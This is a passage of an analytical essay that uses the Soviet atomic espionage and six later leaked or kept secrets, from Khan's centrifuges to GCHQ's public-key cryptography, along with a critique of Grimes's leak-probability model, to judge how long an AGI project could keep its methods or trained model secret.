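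The device was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, based on the plan that Moscow had received in October 1945. Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy because they were under pressure to finish quickly. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, adds that Khariton's team was already working on its own design but thought a copy safer. The theft therefore saved work and made a failed first test less likely. Even so, the test came two years later than Kurchatov had first promised.

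### The estimates

Holloway credits stolen secrets with cutting "months or even years" from the Soviet program, in Carnegie Quarterly's paraphrase, and says the best estimates put an unaided Soviet bomb in 1951 or 1952. That implies a saving of roughly one and a half to three years. The Federation of American Scientists puts the saving at about two years, "according to some estimates". Holloway's main reason for not estimating a larger saving is that Soviet physicists were already good. In 1941 Khariton and a colleague, Yakov Zeldovich, calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material. They built on a paper that Rudolf Peierls had published openly, after wondering whether he should.

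Wellerstein thinks the time saved is very hard to quantify, because the Soviets did not fully trust the intelligence and repeated all the work themselves. Khariton went further, maintaining that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, since Soviet scientists still had to do the same calculations and experiments. In *Soviet scientists speak out*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he and the physicist Yuri Smirnov reject the KGB's claim that espionage, rather than science, produced the bomb.

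*New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (Holloway, 1996) describes a bitter quarrel in Russia over whether the scientists or the intelligence services deserved the credit for the Soviet bomb. Both sides had a reputation to protect, so evidence that goes against a witness's own interest is worth more here. Vladimir Barkovsky, an intelligence officer who had handled technical espionage in wartime London, said at the reunion that spying had saved time but had not played the most important role. Kurchatov, a scientist, wrote to a senior official during the project that intelligence had let his team bypass "many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". Together, these statements suggest that spying saved a real but limited amount of time.

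American forecasts offer a rough check, because none explicitly allowed for espionage. Gordin recounts in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted in 1946 that another country would need about five years to build a bomb, which meant 1951. In September 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 the most probable date. Groves's public estimates ran as high as 20 years. Spies explain only part of the gap between these forecasts and the Soviet test in 1949. Gordin thinks that Groves identified the right obstacles but failed to foresee how ruthlessly Stalin would force a ruined economy to overcome them.

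The highest estimate comes from a biography of Melita Norwood, a British communist who passed nuclear secrets to Moscow. History News Network's *British spy Melita Norwood helped speed up USSR's atomic bomb programme* reports the book's claim that she alone saved the Soviets five years by helping them get past problems with their reactors. The article calls the book controversial and notes that its author was her friend. If the claim were right, the first Soviet test would have come in 1954 without her help, later than even the CIA expected, so the claim deserves little weight.

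If Holloway's dates are right, the United States would have led by about five and a half to seven and a half years without the espionage. It actually led by four, so the spies shortened its lead by between a quarter and a half. This supports the critics' second premise, but four years is still far more than the year or so that Yudkowsky wanted for safety work.

### The slowest step

To build a bomb, a country has to produce plutonium or enriched uranium and design a device that will make it explode. It can do these two large jobs at the same time, but the bomb is ready only when both are done. Suppose the material takes five years and the design takes four. If a spy's documents cut the design work to one year, the country still has to wait five years for its material, so the theft saves no time. If the material takes only two years, the same documents save two years, because the country would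 otherwise have waited four years for its own design.

If the material takes *M* years, the design takes *D*, and the theft cuts the design time to *D′*, the time saved is

*s* = max(*M*, *D*) − max(*M*, *D′*),

where "max" means the larger of the two numbers. Put generally, a leak is worth only what it removes from the slowest necessary step, and it stops helping once another step has become the slowest. (For an AI developer, that step may be getting enough computing power.)

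The Soviet Union needed almost four years from August 1945 to make enough plutonium for a bomb, so even a perfect blueprint could not have made a test possible before the summer of 1949. Nobody knows how long an unaided design would have taken, but the first bomb of Soviet design exploded on September 24, 1951, about six years after the crash program began. If an unaided design would also have taken about six years, the theft saved about two, which is in the middle of Holloway's range. This estimate is rough, because the designers spent their first years copying the American bomb and then learned from testing the copy.

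The first obstacle was a shortage of uranium. The Soviet Union had about five tonnes in 1945, and the Mayak reactor alone would need 150. Groves had secretly secured 97% of the world's known supply. More than 250 survey teams searched the Soviet Union for ore. Soviet scientists also found a hidden stock in eastern Germany, which Reed and Kramish put at 45 tonnes of uranium and Holloway at 100 tons of uranium oxide. Kurchatov reckoned that this stock saved a year in building the experimental reactor. The find may have been worth a good part of what all the spies achieved, because the uranium shortage was holding everything else back.

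The next obstacle was turning the uranium into plutonium. The Mayak reactor stood in a pit 40 meters deep and needed 365 tonnes of very pure graphite. Chemists had expected their extraction process to purify the plutonium by a factor of a million, but the actual factor was only 860, so they had to develop a new process. Holloway writes that engineers had to shut the first reactor down for a year. The dates that Reed and Kramish give don't leave time for a year-long shutdown before the test, so it was probably shorter.

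The Soviets took 32 months to get from their first chain reaction to their first nuclear explosion, and the Americans had taken 31. The stolen documents evidently did not make the Soviets faster than the Americans had been, although the Soviet Union, devastated by war, might have needed much longer without them.

Some of the stolen material did cover plutonium and uranium production. *Notes on Dark Sun* quotes the physicist Yakov Terletsky, who found about 10,000 pages of mostly American reports in the safes of a Soviet atomic intelligence office after the war. The reports covered reactors and uranium enrichment as well as the bomb. Someone had also warned Kurchatov about reactor poisoning, in which waste products absorb neutrons and can stop the chain reaction. The Mayak reactor started up with enough spare capacity to overcome it.

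Fuchs's most valuable contribution may have been the warning that plutonium made in a reactor would not work in the simplest kind of bomb, which fires one piece of fissile material into another, as in a gun. Some of the plutonium's atoms split spontaneously and set off the chain reaction too early. The Soviets had no plutonium to test, and Holloway says this information was entirely new to them. Without it, they might have discovered the problem only in 1948 or 1949, once Mayak had made some plutonium, and had to start designing an implosion bomb then, instead of designing it while they were still working to produce plutonium.

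### How Soviet secrecy reduced the value of the theft

Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues that he had American documents, so he steered them by suggesting ideas at seminars and promising lines of research, and gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. Many scientists assumed another Soviet group was working on the same problem. Khariton saw some of the intelligence, but the people under him had to work out the results again. When the history became public around the end of the Soviet period, some of them were upset to learn how much their leaders had known.

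Beria wanted everything done twice because he trusted neither the stolen information nor his own scientists. One KGB officer said that Beria suspected from the start that the Americans were luring the Soviet Union into spending huge sums on something that would not work. After the 1949 test, Beria asked a physicist who had watched an American nuclear test in 1946 whether this one had looked the same. The American design was useful to him partly as a standard for checking his scientists' work.

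Repeating the work used up some of the time the theft could have saved. It was probably still faster than starting from nothing, because a scientist who knows which approach succeeded can skip the ones that failed.

The hydrogen bomb shows that a stolen idea can also mislead. In 1948 Fuchs gave the Soviets an account of an early American design. Beria's organization set up two groups to study hydrogen bombs and showed the intelligence only to Zeldovich's group. The other group included Andrei Sakharov, who came up with the design of the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, tested in 1953. The American design that Fuchs had described could not work, and Holloway reports that Soviet scientists kept trying to develop it until early 1954. The intelligence started Soviet interest in the weapon, but it did little to help them build one and may have hindered them.

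### What the Americans gave away

The Soviets also learned a lot without spying. Hiroshima showed Stalin that the reports Beria had distrusted were true, and that the weapon was even more destructive than Soviet leaders had expected. In January 1946, in a country that had just lost 26 or 27 million people, Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a "Russian scale" and spare no expense, which was far more support than the project had received because of any stolen document.

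Many American scientists argued in the late 1940s that Hiroshima had given away the only real secret, but Wellerstein points out that their argument assumes secrecy was meant to preserve an American monopoly forever. Well-informed generals such as Groves saw secrecy as a way to make a rival spend more time and money. It could still do that after Hiroshima, because the Soviets had yet to learn most of the industrial methods.

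The US government published some of this know-how itself in the Smyth Report. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, that the report contained much about producing the material for the uranium bomb and assembling the weapon, but little about the plutonium bomb. Liya Sokhina, a chemist who extracted plutonium at Mayak, said at the 1996 reunion that both the report and stolen secrets had helped, though Soviet scientists had to do the dangerous work themselves. MacKenzie writes that the report and Fuchs's data gave the Soviets the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had. The Soviets still worked on both plutonium and enriched uranium.

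Any estimate of how much time the spies saved should exclude what the Soviets would have learned anyway from Hiroshima and the Smyth Report. The report mostly helped with producing fissile material, which was the slow step. It left out the design of the plutonium bomb, which was the most valuable information the spies provided.

### Skills that documents could not convey

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi offered another explanation in a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. They argue that bomb-making depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which they define as knowledge that people have not put into words and perhaps cannot (their definition is quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). The usual example is knowing how to ride a bicycle.

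Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* takes part of its evidence from Los Alamos. A future Nobel laureate advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. American weapons designers told the two sociologists in the late 1980s that even the best computer models could not replace judgment, and that a new designer needed about five years to become useful.

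Attempts to copy existing bombs bear more directly on the question of theft. When Khariton asked for 70 people to staff the Soviet weapons laboratory, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Making large, even castings of explosive and firing them simultaneously was especially hard. Britain had a better start, because more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and helped write a manual from memory. Britain still took five years, longer than the original project. In 1944, planners had imagined a research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 the program had more than 5,000, including over 1,000 working on weapons. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and still took several years to master it.

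These cases show that copying was hard work, but not how much of the delay came from missing skills. The Soviet copy took four years largely because it took that long to make enough plutonium. The Soviet bomb designers were ready within two months of that point, so they had learned whatever skills they lacked in 1945 by about the time they needed them. Britain also had less money for making plutonium, struggled to get skilled staff released from other government work, and changed the design because it thought the American method of loading the bomb onto an aircraft was unsafe.

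MacKenzie concedes that the first tests outside the United States all seem to have succeeded, which would be surprising if the work depended heavily on skills that only earlier bomb-makers had. The failure of Livermore's first two tests in 1953 is weak evidence of how much documents help a copier. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had access to all of Los Alamos's documents but deliberately tried something new instead of copying. The designers' testimony is also somewhat less reliable because they were resisting a ban on nuclear tests at the time and had reason to stress how much they learned from testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take shortcuts could build a crude bomb fairly quickly.

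Dennis concludes more modestly that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons program but does not stop it. He adds that a technology can require less tacit knowledge as it matures. Laboratories once relied on a technician with "golden hands" to copy DNA by PCR, and now they buy a machine that does it. Someone who steals the instructions after that point has much less to learn.

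## Later secret programs that leaked and programs that held

The Manhattan Project was huge and rushed, and it admitted scientists whom an ally had vetted, so it may have been unusually easy to penetrate. Six other cases help show whether it was typical. Three are leaks: the centrifuge designs that reached Pakistan, the warhead data that reached China, and the files and hacking tools that the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost between 2013 and 2017. The other three are secrets that held for years: unpublished results on nuclear fission (slightly older than the Manhattan Project), the Soviet biological weapons program, and a British invention in cryptography.

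### Centrifuge designs and A. Q. Khan

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. In the 1960s the United States pressed the Netherlands and other countries to classify the technology, partly because it feared a foreigner might get the designs. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany then developed centrifuges together through a consortium called URENCO. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for FDO, a Dutch contractor to URENCO, from 1972 to 1975.

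Khan seems to have come across the designs almost by accident. Nonpro Archive's *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, reports that a misunderstanding led his employer to give him secret documents he should not have seen. All three governments were supposed to approve any outsider who worked on the project, but a Dutch security officer never told their joint commission about him. He spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge and several more days in a part of the URENCO site known as the "brain box", and colleagues saw him in the production area with a writing pad. He could also take documents home, where his wife helped translate them. The file gives no sign that he was collecting for Pakistan before 1975. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974, which may have changed his mind.

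Dutch officials did notice him. He had asked staff to photograph centrifuge drawings, and someone reportedly saw him asking suspicious questions at a nuclear trade show, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005). In October 1975 FDO moved him off enrichment work, and he left for Pakistan two months later. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that Ruud Lubbers, then the Dutch economy minister, later said the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that it could follow him. The Dutch did not tell their British and German partners for four years. In a House of Commons debate (Hansard, 1979), one member asked why they had waited so long and complained that neither the joint committee nor the British department responsible had the Dutch report on the affair, which he said created "something of a smell".

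The published government report could not establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken or passed on secret data, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy. The archive adds that a secret version from July 1979 found that he had been able to copy the 4M centrifuge, then a very advanced model. Khan denied passing documents to Pakistan, but the centrifuges Pakistan went on to build were URENCO designs, which leaves little doubt that heaided the program with stolen information.

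Pakistan began buying centrifuge parts from URENCO's European suppliers in August 1975, before Khan had left. It still took a long time to use what he brought. Arms Control Wonk (2006) quotes Western officials as saying that Pakistan gave up on its first URENCO design around 1985 and switched to another. In 2004 Khan confessed to selling the technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran between 1986 and 1993, but the sales must have continued after that. Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* reports that Libya set out in 2000 to get a more advanced centrifuge and ordered parts for 10,000 machines, which began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002. By then Iran had around 920 of the simpler model. One employee's access in the 1970s was still helping new countries toward enrichment almost thirty years later.

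### The W88 warhead and the case against Wen Ho Lee

The W88 is the warhead on the American Trident II submarine missile, and in the 1990s it was the most advanced in the US arsenal. The United States learned that China knew something about the warhead's design from a pile of Chinese government documents, which a Chinese man whom nobody had recruited gave the CIA in 1995. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem*, one of them was stamped "secret" and contained design information on the W88. The CIA later came to believe the man worked for Chinese intelligence, which would mean that China had revealed its own success on purpose, for reasons nobody has explained.

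A House committee led by Christopher Cox reported in May 1999 that China had stolen classified information on the W88 and six other American warheads. A presidential advisory board described the Department of Energy, which runs the weapons laboratories, as a "dysfunctional bureaucracy", and Congress created a new agency within the department to manage nuclear weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2000).

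Critics accepted that China had spied but doubted that it had gained as much as the Cox Report claimed. A month before the report came out, the US intelligence agencies published their own damage assessment. They agreed that China had obtained classified warhead information and said this had probably helped its program. But they said Chinese designers had also used open publications, contacts with foreign scientists and their own research, and that nobody could tell how much each had contributed. The agencies saw no sign that China had yet deployed a new weapon as a result. Later that year, specialists at Stanford argued that the Cox Report got important facts wrong and drew conclusions that its evidence did not support.

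The Energy Department's first inquiry into the W88 leak pointed to Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist in the Los Alamos division that designs warheads. The FBI never found evidence that he was involved (Wise, 2000, *Lee's Free, But Mystery Remains*), but investigators did find that he had copied weapons files onto unsecured computers and tapes. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts, and he spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologized to him. How China got the data is still unknown.

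The W88 affair therefore supports only part of the critics' case. Some details of a closely guarded design evidently reached China within about five years after the warhead entered service around 1990. But the public record does not show how much China obtained, who supplied it, or whether it saved China any time. The affair also shows that a badly run leak investigation can do further harm by focusing on an innocent suspect while the real source stays hidden.

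### The NSA's documents and hacking tools

In June 2013 journalists began publishing files that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had taken from the agency. The files described surveillance programs, some of which had been running for more than a decade, although newspapers had already reported parts of them. The agency's targets could now see what to avoid. Technology companies encrypted more of their traffic, and in 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Like most of the atomic spies, Snowden acted out of conviction, but he gave the secrets to the public and identified himself within days.

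The second loss was worse, according to the officials and experts interviewed for the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted NSA hacking tools online and said it was auctioning a second, encrypted archive. Schneier (2017), in *Shadow Brokers Releases the Rest of Their NSA Hacking Tools*, admits he thought that archive was random data until the group released the key in April 2017. Later that month the group published EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers across a network.

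Nobody has publicly established how the tools got out. Fortune (2016) carried a Reuters report that investigators were examining whether an NSA operative had carelessly left them on a remote computer and Russian hackers had found them there. Fifteen months into the inquiry, officials still did not know whether they were dealing with a hack, an insider or both. They had arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who took home large amounts of classified material, but the Shadow Brokers stayed active while he was in custody. *Ghost hackers* (2026) reports that nobody has been charged over the leak. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, argues in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* that the culprit was probably a state, because the group waited about three years after the theft to publish anything, and criminals would have used the tools for profit.

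The NSA had some warning and told Microsoft about the flaw behind EternalBlue. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, a month before the tool became public, but many users did not install it. On May 12, about four weeks after the tool's release, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked up computers around the world and demanded payment to unlock them. Investigators suspected North Korea, which Schneier thinks was probably not capable of hacking the NSA. In June another attack, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue and did even more damage, although an expert had told Fortune (2017) that WannaCry was probably the worst that would come of the published tools.

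Pakistan was still changing centrifuge designs ten years after Khan left the Netherlands, while others took only a few weeks to turn the NSA's stolen tools into weapons. The tools were finished software, so anyone with a copy could use them. Someone also modified one to work on newer Cisco software, according to De Tomas Colatin's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*. A stolen AI model would be more like EternalBlue than a centrifuge drawing, although running it on a large scale takes far more hardware.

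### The fission results that physicists withheld

Szilard's attempt to stop publication in 1939 failed, but he had more success a year later. Weart, drawing on the participants' papers in *Scientists with a secret*, describes the original plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing while friendly laboratories exchanged manuscripts. Joliot-Curie's team refused, partly because an American press release had wrongly suggested that others had already published the team's discovery. The French results appeared in April 1939 and prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

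In February 1940 Szilard held back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. That spring, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, and Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, eventually took Szilard's side. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor could make what is now called plutonium. But in June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step in making plutonium, because they had not seen its connection with fission. Protests over their paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuade journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject, without any government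 involvement.

The carbon figure mattered because most reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water both work, but heavy water was extremely scarce. Germany chose heavy water and never got enough. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites the episode in discussing whether the US government could classify AI research.

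The secret was probably worth less than that. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) re-examines the German reports. In January 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe put carbon's absorption at 7.5 millibarns (a measure of how readily its atoms capture neutrons), just below the 7.8 that a colleague had calculated as the limit for a reactor. Fermi's withheld figure was 3.0, which Park and colleagues think he reached only through errors in his method. Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist on the project, had already predicted the same number from theory. A few months after Bothe's experiment, another German physicist found boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, in the graphite Bothe had used. The German Army knew about the boron when it rejected graphite in February 1942, but thought purer graphite was practically impossible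 to make. Imports of American petroleum coke, the raw material for the best graphite, had stopped two years earlier. The Americans solved the problem only in 1942, with exceptionally clean coke from Pennsylvania.

If they are right, obtaining raw materials was Germany's slowest step, and reading Fermi's paper would not have changed that. The paper might still have encouraged the Germans to look harder for pure graphite while they had time. Two of Joliot-Curie's colleagues, who had fled to Cambridge, overestimated carbon's neutron absorption much as Bothe did, but they could check their work against Fermi's.

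The absence of published fission research was itself a clue. After the German invasion in 1941, the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov, who was serving with the air force near Voronezh, went to the university library to see how foreign colleagues had received one of his discoveries. *An Early History of Heavy Water* recounts that every scientist he knew to be working on fission had disappeared from the journals. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program. Ord dates the Soviet inference to 1940, but American censorship had barely begun then. Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) says Stalin promptly did as Flerov asked. The New York Review of Books review of Holloway's book is more careful, finding it unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference. Soviet intelligence already had the MAUD report by then, and Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that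 information about German work, which reached Stalin by another route, also played a part.

### The Soviet germ weapons program

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons and then secretly built the world's largest program to make them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants. Those institutes and plants worked under the cover of civilian bodies such as the agriculture and health ministries and Biopreparat, supposedly a pharmaceutical organization. The Federation of American Scientists gives an estimate of more than 40,000 workers, including 9,000 scientists.

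Western governments suspected some of this, especially after a 1979 anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. He revealed that the program was ten times as large as British and American intelligence had thought. A second senior defector, Ken Alibek, followed in 1992.

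Even then the secret came out slowly. Documents described in History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that Soviet leaders debated how to continue the cover-up and rejected British and American protests. Britain also kept quiet about its source, Pasechnik, whom a newspaper first named in 1994. Parts of the program are still secret. Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearances to learn how the leadership made its decisions, so the defectors could not reveal that. The officers who ran the military side have never given an honest account of it, and the documents remain classified.

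Foreign governments mainly used what they learned to press Moscow to stop. The greater worry about proliferation came after 1991, when Biopreparat lost more than half its scientific staff and many of them left Russia, taking their skills with them.

Biopreparat hid its purpose from capable and highly motivated intelligence services for about fifteen years, which makes it the strongest of the six cases against the view that a large program must leak within a few years. The technology made its purpose easier to hide, because a plant that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes germ weapons.

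### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, suggested that they might not need to. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the result. Anyone can use the published number to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the two primes can easily decrypt it, and working them out from the product would take impractically long. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, then found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others can hear.

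GCHQ kept all this secret until December 1997, when it began to publish the original papers. By then the ideas had been public for two decades. The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and Williamson's method in 1976. A year later, three researchers at MIT announced RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* says Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepts that GCHQ invented the idea in parallel.

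Nobody is known to have stolen the secret, but outsiders matched Ellis's idea after about six years and Cocks's method after about four. For the next twenty years, secrecy protected little more than the fact that GCHQ had got there first. GCHQ also made little use of its head start. Schneier argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the agency did not see the invention as a solution to key distribution and never thought of digital signatures, because military networks have different needs from businesses and private people. Outsiders saw those uses and built much of the internet's security on them.

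### The six cases compared

| Case | Who was involved | Kind of secret | How it got out | How long it held | What others did with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URENCO centrifuges | Three countries and their contractors | How to build a machine | A contractor's employee copied designs | Roughly a decade from classification | Pakistan enriched uranium and Khan supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea |
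| W88 warhead | Weapons laboratories, the Navy and contractors | Design data | Unknown | At most about five years in service | Disputed; no new Chinese weapon in service by 1999 |
| NSA files and tools | A large agency and its contractors | Surveillance programs; finished software | Snowden took files; the source of the tools is unknown | Over a decade for some programs; the tools leaked publicly about three years after their theft | Targets and companies adapted; attackers reused the tools within weeks |
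| Fission results | A small community of physicists and editors | Measurements and ideas | Soviet spies; the silence was itself a clue | Five years from Germany, about three from the Soviet Union | Germany never had them; the Soviet Union built reactors |
| Biopreparat | Perhaps 40,000 or more | Existence, purpose and scale | Senior staff defected | About fifteen years | Britain and the United States protested |
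| Public-key cryptography | A few mathematicians and their superiors | An idea and two methods | Outsiders rediscovered it | Two to six years before rediscovery; 27 until GCHQ disclosed it | Researchers and companies secured the internet |

The Manhattan Project lost its secrets the way most of these programs did, through people with legitimate access. An insider may also have been responsible for the NSA's second loss. Khan and Snowden worked for contractors and, like Fuchs, gained access through an organization other than the one that owned the secret. But the spying began especially early in the Manhattan Project. Fuchs and Hall were helping the Soviet Union while the Americans were still inventing the bomb, whereas Khan copied a machine that engineers had been developing for years.

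### What the historical record leaves out

A list like this makes secrecy look weaker than it is, because it leaves out the most successful secrets, which historians have never heard of. The share of secrets in the list that held is therefore not the chance that a secret will hold. If GCHQ had never published its papers, public-key cryptography would appear only as an American academic discovery.

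Undetected thefts are also missing from the record, which makes secrecy look stronger than it was. The W88 leak came to light apparently because China chose to show the CIA a document, and the public learned of the NSA's stolen tools because the thief posted them. If the thieves had kept quiet, both programs would have looked secure, at least to outsiders. The FBI and MI5 would also have known much less about the atomic spies if codebreakers had not read old Soviet cables.

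An invented example shows how much these gaps can matter. Suppose that 100 programs have secrets, 40 of them suffer a theft, and half of those thefts become known. There are then 20 known leaks, and the other 80 programs seem to have held. If governments eventually declassify a quarter of those 80, historians will see 20 leaks and 20 apparent successes, and conclude that half of all programs leak. If governments declassify half of them, historians will see 40 apparent successes and conclude that a third of programs leak. The true figure is 40% in both cases, and some of the apparently successful programs suffered thefts that nobody noticed.

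Arms control inspectors have run into the second problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes an inspection system that concentrated on the nuclear sites countries had declared. It repeatedly missed undeclared sites, and Iraq came close to a bomb while inspectors were visiting. The system's record would have looked clean until someone found the hidden sites. Baker credits the strongest later systems with "zero known major failures", which excludes any failures nobody has discovered. That record is still better evidence than the same claim about an ordinary secret program, because those systems also caught the few serious violations that came to light.

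For projects as large as an AGI effort, the historical record is probably missing more undetected thefts than programs that stayed secret. A few mathematicians can keep a secret until they die, but a program with tens of thousands of employees, large buildings and a budget usually becomes known eventually, as Biopreparat did. Few successes on that scale can therefore be missing from the record. But a spy who copied such a program's files could easily remain unknown. If some did, the record makes large programs look safer from theft than they were. That is the likely direction of the error, but nobody can measure its size.

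### Why some secrets lasted

Few people were involved in the GCHQ secret and the fission results, so there were fewer possible spies and fewer chances for a slip. Breit's committee could reach nearly everyone in American fission research by post. But Biopreparat had perhaps 40,000 workers and stayed secret longer than the fission results did, because it kept most of those workers from understanding the whole program. Small numbers therefore help but aren't necessary. An AGI project could also restrict its most valuable methods to a small group, as Yudkowsky recommends, even if the company employs thousands. The finished model would be harder to protect, because many engineers may need to work on it and it runs on many machines.

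Secrets also lasted when no capable rival was trying to get them. Germany barely spied on American physics, and no one was looking for GCHQ's invention because no one outside knew it existed. The Soviet Union did want American fission research and had much of it within three years. An AGI project would face determined rivals from the start, including other companies and foreign governments. They would also be working on the same problems, so they might rediscover its ideas sooner than the six years that academic cryptographers needed. Academic cryptography was a small field at the time, and no large companies were racing to make the same discovery.

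The Soviet state helped keep Biopreparat secret by controlling the press and foreign travel, and the program's scientists could not resign and join a competitor. Pasechnik escaped only when he was on a trip to Paris. An American or British company has none of these powers, and its staff can leave for a rival. A project run by the Chinese state could come much closer to Soviet levels of control. Closure by these means also wastes effort, as when Soviet bomb designers had to repeat work that their own leaders already had on paper. The physicists of 1940 had no such powers, but they kept their work secret because the war led nearly all of them to believe that silence was necessary. An AGI project could also have a shared belief in the danger, which is close to what Yudkowsky's "adequate" grade for closure requires.

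Most of these secrets lasted longer than the year or so that Yudkowsky wanted for safety work. That is encouraging for a project that mainly needs to protect ideas, but much less so for one that has to protect a trained model. Of the six secrets, only EternalBlue was finished software, and attackers were using it worldwide within a month of its release.

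## Estimating the chance of a leak from headcount and time

A simple model can estimate the risk of a leak from headcount, time, and the leak rate, which is the chance that any one insider discloses the secret in a given year. Leak rates from past cases differ by a factor of several hundred, depending on what counts as a leak and who counts as an insider.

### Grimes's model

David Robert Grimes, a physicist and cancer researcher, built the best-known version of this estimate to test conspiracy theories. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), he asked, for example, how long NASA could have hidden a faked moon landing if all 411,000 people it employed at its peak had known. He assumed that insiders generally want to keep the secret, that each has the same small chance of leaking it every year, that they leak independently, and that one leak would expose the secret.

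Call one person's chance of leaking in a year *p*. The chance that this person stays silent for the year is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *N* insiders do is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one leak in a year is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes puts this into the Poisson formula, the standard tool for rare and independent events, to get the chance of exposure by year *t*:

chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*)),

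where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. When *N* times *p* is well below one, this is almost the same as

chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−*Npt*).

The expected number of leaks is *Npt*. If *p* is 4 in a million, a project with 1,000 people has 0.02 expected leaks over five years, so its chance of exposure is about 2%.

The Dutch skeptics' site Kloptdatwel pointed out in *Lek in samenzweringsuitlekformule* (2016) that the shorter formula is correct and that Grimes's version understates the risk for very large groups. Grimes used the probability of at least one leak in a year, but the Poisson formula needs the average number of leaks, which can be more than one. For a faked moon landing, Grimes calculated that the chance of exposure would pass 95% after 3.7 years, while the shorter formula gives 1.8 years.

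The same mistake makes Grimes's answers depend on the unit of time. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) kept his old leak rate but worked in weeks instead of years. He found that a plot involving 2.1 million telecom workers would more likely than not be exposed within five weeks. His yearly formula gives 36 weeks for the same plot, while the shorter formula gives about four weeks in either unit.

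### Where the leak rate came from

Grimes estimated *p* from three American scandals. He assumed that by the time each one broke, the chance of exposure had reached at least 50%.

| Scandal | People | Years until exposure | Estimated leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA's PRISM program, which collected internet users' data | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
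| Unsound forensic work at the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes deliberately used headcounts that were too high. The NSA figure is the agency's whole staff, and the Tuskegee figure is the entire modern officer corps of the US Public Health Service. A larger headcount lowers the estimated leak rate per person, so Grimes regarded the lowest of the three rates as the best case for keeping a secret.

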